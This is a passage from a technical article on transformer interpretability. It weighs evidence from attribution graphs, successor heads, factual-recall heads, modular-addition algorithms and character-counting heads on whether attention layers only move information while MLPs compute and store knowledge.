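| Rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of one feature on another | 0.72 |
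| Cosine similarity of a perturbation's effects in the frozen and original models, one layer later | about 0.8 |

The 50% figure comes from prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it is weak evidence about easy text. The frozen version from step 3 reproduces the original output exactly only because the error terms make up any difference. The last figure gets much worse over several layers because the discrepancies compound.

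None of these numbers isolates the error caused by freezing attention. The next-token test ran attention normally, and the error figure covers only MLPs. In the perturbation experiments on their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed at their original values, so those experiments can't detect effects that work by changing where a head attends.

### The question a frozen graph leaves open

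Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that their graphs account for information that flows between positions, "but not why the model moved that information". They found that this made the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

One example was the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completed with "Sally". The graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but did not show why the model picked that token. The 2021 work on two-layer models could explain this, and the team conceded that the case might be a kind of regression. Another example was a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but left out the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct.

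The published case studies covered prompts where attention was not central. Choosing such cases is a sensible way to develop a method, but success on them can't show how often the decisive computation happens in MLPs. The team also did not estimate how many prompts the method fails on because attention is central.

### Sparse units for attention

In 2024 researchers gave attention readable units too, by training sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers. If the attention pattern is held fixed, each feature's activation splits exactly into contributions from each head and each earlier position, which shows where it came from. Anthropic's team added such features to its graphs, but *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, calls them only "moderately useful". The new nodes often resembled features already in the graphs or ones a reader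 could have guessed, and they couldn't explain how attention patterns form.

The same report describes a more flexible design, the multi-token transcoder. Each feature has an encoder at the source position and a decoder at the destination, connected by a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. The mixture can include a pattern in which every token attends only to itself, so a feature need not move information between positions. Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 such features on an 18-layer model. When the features were trained to predict only the attention output, most moved information, but some were purely local. The team took the local features as a sign that attention heads do some computation within one position.

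Restricting each feature to a single head required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that several heads together perform one function, which researchers call attention superposition.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the attention layer with a version called Lorsa. For Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa has about 32,000 heads per layer instead of 32, with 128 active at a time. Each head reads from one direction and writes to one direction. When Llama computes "36+62=", three Lorsa heads move information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so together they identify 36.

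The researchers tried to simplify the QK side as much, but performance dropped, so they kept its full 128 dimensions and let groups of 128 heads share each QK circuit. Lorsa therefore simplifies the half of attention that was already linear and leaves the half that compares queries with keys about as complicated as before. On an automated test of readability in the smaller Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads beat autoencoder features in 6 of 24 comparisons, lost in 3 and tied in 15.

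### Explaining where a head attends

A head's score before the softmax is a product of two vectors, one at each position. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. With activations $a_i$ and feature vectors $f_i$ at the query position, and $b_j$ and $g_j$ at the key position,

$$\text{score}=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(f_i^TW_{QK}\,g_j\big)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

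If a query feature for "aunt" has activation 2, a key feature for "name of an aunt" has activation 3, and the bracket for this pair is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. With a hundred active features at each position, one score is the sum of 10,000 such terms, though a few may account for most of the total.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) combine QK attribution with a record of how much each head contributes to each edge. For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads seemed to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. For the multiple-choice question, they attended to a "correct answer" feature, whose origin was partly hidden by error terms. The researchers also found heads that check whether two things agree, such as a banana and the colour yellow.

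According to the article's opening, attention layers "conditionally move and process information between context positions". In 2021, the fundamental action of a head was described only as moving information.

The repair has drawbacks. The number of possible chains of heads between distant transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the team switched to autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Every path then passes through at most one head between nodes, but the links through MLPs are no longer linear. The sum also explains only a raw score, while the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of the others. In the earlier example where "keep" lost most of its weight to a higher-scoring token, the attribution for "keep" would not have changed.

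In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for small sets of token features that cause a head to attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into interpretable parts and measures how much of an attention score those parts do not explain.

The most complete successor so far comes from OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Lorsa. The team announced "complete replacement models" on 12 February 2026, according to the release notes of its software package, *Llamascopium*. These use transcoders for the MLPs and Lorsa for attention. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, in which circles stand for MLP features and triangles for attention. Selecting a triangle lists the pairs of features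 that made it attend.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) say that nobody yet knows how to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. In autoencoders on attention outputs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa, each feature writes along one direction, so a single behaviour such as copying any token gets split into many features. The researchers also say they have no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model, despite earlier results that pointed to it.

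The version with frozen attention patterns remains in use. Anthropic publicly released its circuit-tracing tools in May 2025, and the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still describes circuit tracing with fixed attention patterns. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which improves the training of transcoders, also replaces only the MLPs. Compared with its per-layer counterpart, it increases the share of influence that bypasses error terms by 0.04.

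### Assuming the division or finding it

An attribution graph with frozen attention cannot show a head comparing two tokens, because the attention patterns that result from this comparison are fixed before the graph is built. The claim that the non-linear computation happens in MLPs is therefore an assumption of the method, so the graphs are not evidence for it.

These tools can more easily contradict the claim that heads pass on what they read, because an edge that runs through attention can connect two different concepts. This happened when Haiku completed a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit". The graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", which Kamath and colleagues later traced to a limited set of heads. The local features in multi-token transcoders are another result that could have been different.

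Freezing can also shape a conclusion. In Haiku's graph for 36+59, some features respond to a pair, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues argued that an intermediate step like this is unavoidable. A feature's input $h$ is a sum with one term per operand, so

$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4)$$

A feature that is active for 1+4 and 2+3 must then also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. But the equation holds only if the attention patterns don't depend on the operands. It would not apply to a head that combined the two numbers in its attention score, as the hand-built AND head combined two bits. The team has evidence that the pair features exist and affect the answer. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features switched off the matching pair features and changed the answer from 95 to 98. The argument that the model *needs*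 the pair features still depends on treating the attention patterns as frozen.

The best defence of freezing attention patterns is that it is an explicit approximation. Ameisen and colleagues describe it as separating the question of what a model does given its attention patterns from the question of why it has those patterns. Researchers can test whether the split is harmless by changing a feature in the real model, letting the patterns respond, and comparing the outcome with the graph's prediction.

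Kamath and colleagues ran a test close to this one on an "Aunt Sally" prompt. They suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features only where they enter the attention scores of selected heads, and Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, but on fewer than half as many when the attention patterns of all other heads were frozen. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start to. Freezing the patterns prevents this. On this prompt, freezing made the model look easier to disrupt than it is.

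## 2022 to 2026: findings that do not fit the division

A graph built on frozen attention patterns cannot show whether attention computes anything, but several other kinds of study can. They provide evidence on the three claims that the architecture does not settle: that a head only moves what it reads, that the non-linear computation happens in the MLPs, and that knowledge is stored in the MLPs.

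### A neuron built from an attention head

The proof by Robert Huben and Valerie Morris that heads can take over the work of MLPs, in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, uses one head per neuron. Each head reproduces the activation function SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

$$\text{SiLU}(s)=s\,\sigma(s),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Let $s$ be the number that the neuron's input weights produce at some position. The head works as follows:

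1. The model gets one extra position with a fixed "bias" vector, and a special mask lets every other position attend only to itself and to the bias.
2. The position scores itself at 0 and the bias at $-s$. The softmax then gives the position a weight of $1/(1+e^{-s})=\sigma(s)$ on itself.
3. The value matrix reads $s$ from the position itself and 0 from the bias.
4. The weighted sum is $s\,\sigma(s)$, and the output matrix multiplies it by the neuron's output weights.

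For $s=2$, the position puts a weight of 0.88 on itself and the head outputs 1.76. For $s=-2$, the weight is 0.12 and the output is −0.24. Scaling the input lets the same head approximate ReLU to any desired accuracy, or GeLU with an error of at most about 0.02.

This head moves no information between positions, since the bias contributes zero. The construction would add 49,152 heads to each layer of GPT-3, which has 96. Huben and Morris also showed how to write the special mask into the weights, but for a model like GPT-2 this requires weights with values in the billions. Such weights interact badly with common training methods, so training is unlikely to find this solution.

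Similar proofs exist for storage. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023) proves that a single attention layer without an MLP can memorise a number of examples proportional to its number of heads. With heads of the 2017 size, the bound is roughly one example per thousand parameters, up to a constant factor. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) compares attention-only models with models that have one head, an MLP and the same number of parameters. Accuracy grew linearly with the parameter count only in the attention-only models. Attention can therefore store many associations, but neither result shows where a language model trained with both kinds of layer stores facts.

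### Two ways to add on a clock face

Small networks trained on arithmetic show which solutions training produces when both attention and MLP layers are available. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so $8+6=2$ on a 12-hour face. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer solved this task using angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this solution the clock algorithm and reports that networks of similar design often learn a different one, the pizza algorithm.

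Both start by placing each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a full turn divided by the modulus, or a multiple of that. The clock algorithm adds the angles with the identity

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and its counterpart for the sine. Each term multiplies something about $a$ by something about $b$, and the two numbers start at different positions.

A head that reads both numbers can supply such products. Suppose it gives them attention scores $s_a$ and $s_b$ and values $v_a$ and $v_b$, and ignores everything else. If the scores are close together, its output is approximately

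$$\tfrac12(v_a+v_b)+\tfrac14(s_a-s_b)(v_a-v_b)$$

Multiplying out the second part gives the cross terms $-\tfrac14(s_av_b+s_bv_a)$. If the scores and values are both cosines, these terms sum to $-\tfrac12\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$, which is the product required for the identity, up to a constant. This product arises because the two tokens share a fixed total of attention, so the weight on $a$ depends on $b$.

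If the weights are instead fixed at one half, only the average remains. The pizza algorithm works with this average, the midpoint between the two points on the circle. Here are four pairs that all add up to 2 on a 12-hour face:

| Pair | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 30° | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 240°, 180° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 330°, 90° | 30° | 0.5 |
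| 10 + 4 | 300°, 120° | none | 0 |

The directions 30° and 210° are the two ends of one line through the centre, so the sum determines the line. An MLP can identify the line from either end by taking absolute values, each of which needs two neurons because $|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$. The pair 10 + 4 lands on the centre and gives no information. A network can handle such pairs by running several versions of the algorithm at different frequencies, and the trained models often contained several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm.

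The pizza algorithm fits the division of labour because attention combines the two numbers with equal weights and the MLP works out the answer. The clock algorithm does not fit when attention computes the products it needs. The models switched abruptly between the two algorithms as their width and the strength of their attention changed, as expected if the clock algorithm depends on attention's ability to multiply. An MLP can also do the multiplying, and the one in the attention-free network in *Multiplication Beyond Groups* must have done so, because it was the network's only non-linear part.

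*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two solutions implement the same abstract algorithm. In both, neurons fall into clusters that respond to evenly spaced numbers. In one pizza network with modulus 59, a neuron in the cluster with frequency 15 that responds to $a$ also responds to $a+4$ and $a-4$, because $59/15\approx3.93$. Each cluster narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and adding the clusters together singles out one of them. If this is right, neither the task nor the abstract algorithm determines the division of labour, because two networks can implement the same algorithm but do the multiplication in different components.

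The clock algorithm is a counterexample to the claim that non-linear work happens in the MLPs, however one defines "move", because it uses attention to multiply two inputs, and a product of two inputs isn't linear. However, both the clock and pizza algorithms come from toy networks.

### Heads that turn Monday into Tuesday

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads in language models that do not pass on what they read but the next item in its sequence. They tested each head in three steps:

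1. They took a token such as "Monday" and passed its vector through the model's first MLP.
2. They multiplied the result by the head's OV matrix and converted it to word scores. This gives the head's direct effect when it attends only to that token.
3. They counted a success if "Tuesday" scored higher than every other day.

"Successor Heads" tested attention heads on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers up to 200, months, letters and words such as "first". A successor head gives the correct next item for more than half of all the tokens. The paper found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

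A linear map can add one if its input has the right form. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the team found ten features that seem to encode the last digit of an item's place in its sequence. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32", "February", "second" and "twelve". A matrix that maps the feature for 2 to a direction favouring items whose place ends in 3, and does the same for the other digits, increments numbers, months and ordinals alike.

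To test this, Gould and colleagues edited the head's inputs. When they removed the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head favoured "eighth". Such edits, where the new digit was larger than the old one, worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. The edits failed for days of the week and letters, so the head may handle "Monday" in some other way, perhaps with a stored list of pairs.

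The team also examined the head's behavior on 128 passages of ordinary text, each 512 tokens long. Predicting successors accounted for 38% of the head's total reduction in prediction error. The head also completed acronyms, such as "OSD" after attending to "Defense". When it contributed more to the right answer than any other head, it was almost never copying.

Gould and colleagues therefore refute the claim that a head passes on information unchanged. Whether they also refute the claim that a head only moves information depends on whether a fixed linear change counts as moving. Their heads are weak evidence against the claim that MLPs do the non-linear work, because the OV map is linear and the first MLP has already put "February" into a form that one matrix can advance to "March".

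### Heads that add facts

When Geva and colleagues blocked attention in 2023, they found that heads extract a subject's properties during factual recall. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined which heads do this, mainly in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Because a head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, they could measure how much each source position adds to the score of each possible answer. On prompts such as "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", they distinguished four contributions at the last position:

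- Subject heads add properties of the subject. More than ten times as much of their effect on the answer comes from the subject's tokens as from the words for the relation.
- Relation heads show the opposite ratio. They read "plays the sport of" and promote many sports, whoever the subject is.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
- The MLPs promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

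The correct answer gets the highest score because more than one head adds to it. Suppose a subject head adds 3 to the scores of "basketball" and "NBA", and a relation head adds 2 to the scores of "basketball", "tennis" and "golf". Then "basketball" has 5, "NBA" has 3, and "tennis" and "golf" have 2 each.

Subject heads promote facts about the subject even when the prompt asks for something else. One of them promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This head appears to output a person's sport every time, and it seems fair to call that movement. Relation heads are harder to classify. Patching in their outputs from other prompts didn't reduce performance on average, so these heads do not depend on the subject. They supply a general association between a kind of question and a set of answers.

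Chughtai and colleagues' results don't settle where the facts are stored. They adopt Meng and colleagues' account, in which early MLPs have already added facts to the vector that subject heads read. The list of sports might be in a relation head's OV matrix, or an earlier MLP might have written it at the position of "sport". Measuring what a head adds to the final scores can't distinguish these possibilities, so the results are compatible with the claim that knowledge is stored in the MLPs. But at the last position the usual roles are reversed, because the attention heads supply the specific fact and the MLPs supply a general category.

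The sample was also small and hand-written, and it included only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed evidence against the division. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The tokens the model receives do not indicate their length. It has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word still fits. The team wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Haiku usually put the breaks in the right places from the third line on.

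#### The count

Five heads in the first layer do most of the counting. They read the token vectors before any MLP has changed them. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the preceding newline, and further along it spreads its attention over recent tokens. The shift gives a rough count. Take a head that stays on the newline for 4 tokens and then looks back over at most 8, with about 4 characters per token:

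- If all its attention is on the newline, the line is probably just beginning, and the head writes an estimate of about $4\times4=16$ characters.
- If none is on the newline, the line has at least $4+8=12$ tokens, and the head writes about $12\times4=48$.
- In between, it writes a mixture.

The OV circuit then adjusts the estimate based on whether the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at other points in the line. Together, the five heads predict the true count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

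#### The comparison

The model represents the count along a curve that twists through about six dimensions of its vector space, and the line width along a similar curve at the newline. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose QK matrices rotate one curve against the other, so that a count of $i$ lines up with a width slightly larger than $i$.

A circle shows why this helps. If the count $i$ has the angle $i\theta$ and the width $k$ has the angle $k\theta$, a head that rotates the count by an extra $5\theta$ produces the score

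$$\cos\big((k-i-5)\,\theta\big)$$

One head in Haiku attends most strongly to the newline when exactly 5 characters remain on the line, whatever the line's width. Later layers can use its output to detect that the line is nearly full. That output is much the same with 5 characters left as with 17, but Haiku has several such heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes the distances.

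To test the explanation, the team removed the part of the vector that encodes the count, and prediction suffered mainly where the next token was a newline. They also created an illusion by inserting the string "@@" into ordinary prose. In records of code changes, this string marks a place where counting may have to restart. The insertion drew some of the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 other pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect.

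#### Is this still movement?

Gurnee and colleagues write that a single head's output is a linear combination of its inputs, so it can't bend a curve more than the inputs already bend. The combination is linear only for given attention weights, and here the weights change with the position in the line, so this limit is not clear support for the division, though one could read it that way. Because the weights change, five heads that each write almost along a straight line can add up to a curve. If the attention patterns were frozen, the character count would not change when the line got longer.

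In this task, attention does both the counting and the comparing, and neither is linear in the input. This contradicts, more directly than successor heads do, the claim that non-linear work happens in the MLPs. The last step, deciding whether the next word fits, does suit an MLP. Haiku represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the expected next word in nearly perpendicular directions, and a single threshold on a weighted sum of the two determines whether the word fits, much as a threshold on $a+b$ computes AND.

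The mechanism may not be typical of other models or other counts. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for it in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found clean curves when a token's identity was enough to determine the quantity. When the model had to combine information from several positions, as in counting characters, the representations had more dimensions or no clear structure. Attention heads in Qwen3-4B rotated the curves 4 to 10 times as strongly as heads in the Gemma models did.

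### Evidence for the division

Other experiments support the usual view. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how a model assembles a word that the tokeniser has split in two. The study paired words the model assembled correctly with words it did not, and copied one layer's output from one run into the other. If the copied output closes the gap between success and failure, it carries what the model needs to assemble the word.

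When the two words shared their last token, the attention output of layer 1 closed most of the gap the researchers could account for. Information about the first token had to come from another position, and attention brought it. In 6,254 pairs that shared their first token, layer 1's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while its MLP output closed 53%. The researchers concluded that attention "transmits cross-position information" and the MLP combines it with the token already there.

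The 53% is good evidence that the MLP does something essential. The 1% is less informative because the two words in each pair share a first token, which almost guarantees that result. The head reads the same vector from position 1 in both words, and the outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so there was little difference to copy. The pairs also can't show whether attention transforms the first token's vector while moving it, since any transformation would be the same for both words.

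#### Freezing one part at a time

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested the division in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, which has also appeared as *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*. They trained small Llama-style models from scratch with some of the weights frozen at their random starting values. One version froze the MLPs, and another froze the query and key matrices. A third replaced the attention weights with a random mixing matrix that does not depend on the input.

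For retrieval, the model read up to 30 random key-value pairs and had to return the value for one of the keys. For memorisation, it learned 262,144 arbitrary pairs during training.

| | Fully trained | MLPs frozen | Queries and keys frozen | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from the text | 100% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Memorised pairs | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Bits stored per trained parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |
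| Log perplexity on WikiText-103 (lower is better) | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |

In the first two rows, the model without trained MLPs retrieves perfectly but memorises badly, and with fixed mixing the pattern is reversed. Models with fixed mixing also reached 100% accuracy on ten-digit addition and modular addition. In those tasks attention needs only to bring the digits together, and the MLPs can do the arithmetic.

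The model with frozen MLPs still learned 19% of the 262,144 pairs, or about 50,000 associations, whereas guessing would get 0.2% right. These associations must be stored in the attention, embedding or output matrices. MLPs therefore store a large share of what a fully trained model memorises, but not all of it. Freezing the MLPs also halved the number of trained parameters, so the third row is the fairer comparison. Even there, the fully trained model's 2.98 is a minimum, because it ran out of pairs to learn and might have stored more. Dong and colleagues concluded that MLPs and attention work together on memorisation.

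The retrieval result supports the view that attention moves information but undermines the view that only MLPs transform it. Retrieval requires comparing the query with the keys in the text, and the model does this with untrained MLPs. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure of fixed mixing to its linearity. An attention layer whose weights ignore the input is a linear function of that input, so it can't do what an induction head does. By their account, retrieval depends on the non-linearity inside attention.

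Like the translation models trained without MLPs, these models could adapt to the missing part. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes a design that avoids part of this problem. The researchers train a model on one set of sequences, save the MLP weights, and train it on a second set until it has forgotten the first. They then combine the saved MLP weights with the new attention weights. If recall of the first set returns, the saved MLP weights must hold something specific to those sequences.

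#### Labels taken from attention patterns

Some recent support for the division is weaker than it looks because it comes from attention patterns alone. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts heads by where they attend. "Splitting" heads attend to commas, "transmission" heads gather a logical block at its final token, and "fact-retrieval" heads attend back to the words "True" and "False". These are all routing roles, but an attention pattern shows only where a head attends, so it could hardly suggest any other kind. A successor head that attends to "Monday" and outputs "Tuesday" has the same pattern as a head that copies "Monday".

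The word "transport" also covers different operations. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) lists four findings under that heading, including the heads Wang and colleagues found, which copy names, and those Geva and colleagues found, which extract a property from a subject. Of these two outputs, only the copied name can be read directly from the source token.

### What counts as moving and what counts as routing

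A defender of the division can reply that successor heads do move information, because an OV matrix is linear and applies the same map to everything it reads. On this view, turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" moves the same information in a different form. Linearity is a reasonable place to draw the line, because a fixed matrix can't make its result depend on a second input and so could never compute AND from bits at two positions.

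If every linear map is treated as movement, however, no experiment on OV matrices could count against the claim that heads only move what they read. A linear map can also store facts, since an OV matrix can serve as the same kind of memory that ROME edits in an MLP. Calling the step from "Israel" to "nes" movement therefore keeps the claim that heads only move information, but gives up the claim that stored knowledge is in the MLPs.

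Another reply is that when attention compares tokens, it is choosing where to attend, and that this routing is part of moving information. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the terms this way. When one head affects another's queries or keys, it enables "more complex attention routing", and only an effect on the values changes what the later head moves. This description suits an induction head, where the comparison selects a token and that token's content is the answer.

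The paper concedes that routing can be non-linear and can do much of the computation. It also studies a two-layer model without MLPs that solves the Mary-and-John task, so routing and delivery are sufficient for that task. If routing includes comparing, the claim that non-linear computation happens in the MLPs holds only if routing is excluded by definition.

Describing attention as moving information also fits poorly when the content moved hardly matters. In the hand-built head that computes AND, the value is always 1 and the amount of attention is the answer. Boundary heads come close to this, because they attend to the same newline throughout a line, and the strength of that attention indicates the remaining space. To test whether a head computed the answer through its attention, researchers can replace its value vectors with a constant and check whether later layers still get the answer.

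Careful versions of the summary already allow for some of these findings. Barez and colleagues write that attention modules "primarily route, aggregate, and compose information across token positions", which could cover counting characters (aggregating) and bringing two numbers together (composing). "Primarily" also makes this a claim about how often heads do these things, so a handful of counterexamples can't refute it. Testing it would require taking a random sample of heads from a large model and checking what each one reads, how it chooses and what it writes. The studies of successor heads, factual recall and line breaks can't show how common such heads are, because they all started from a behaviour and looked for the heads responsible for it.
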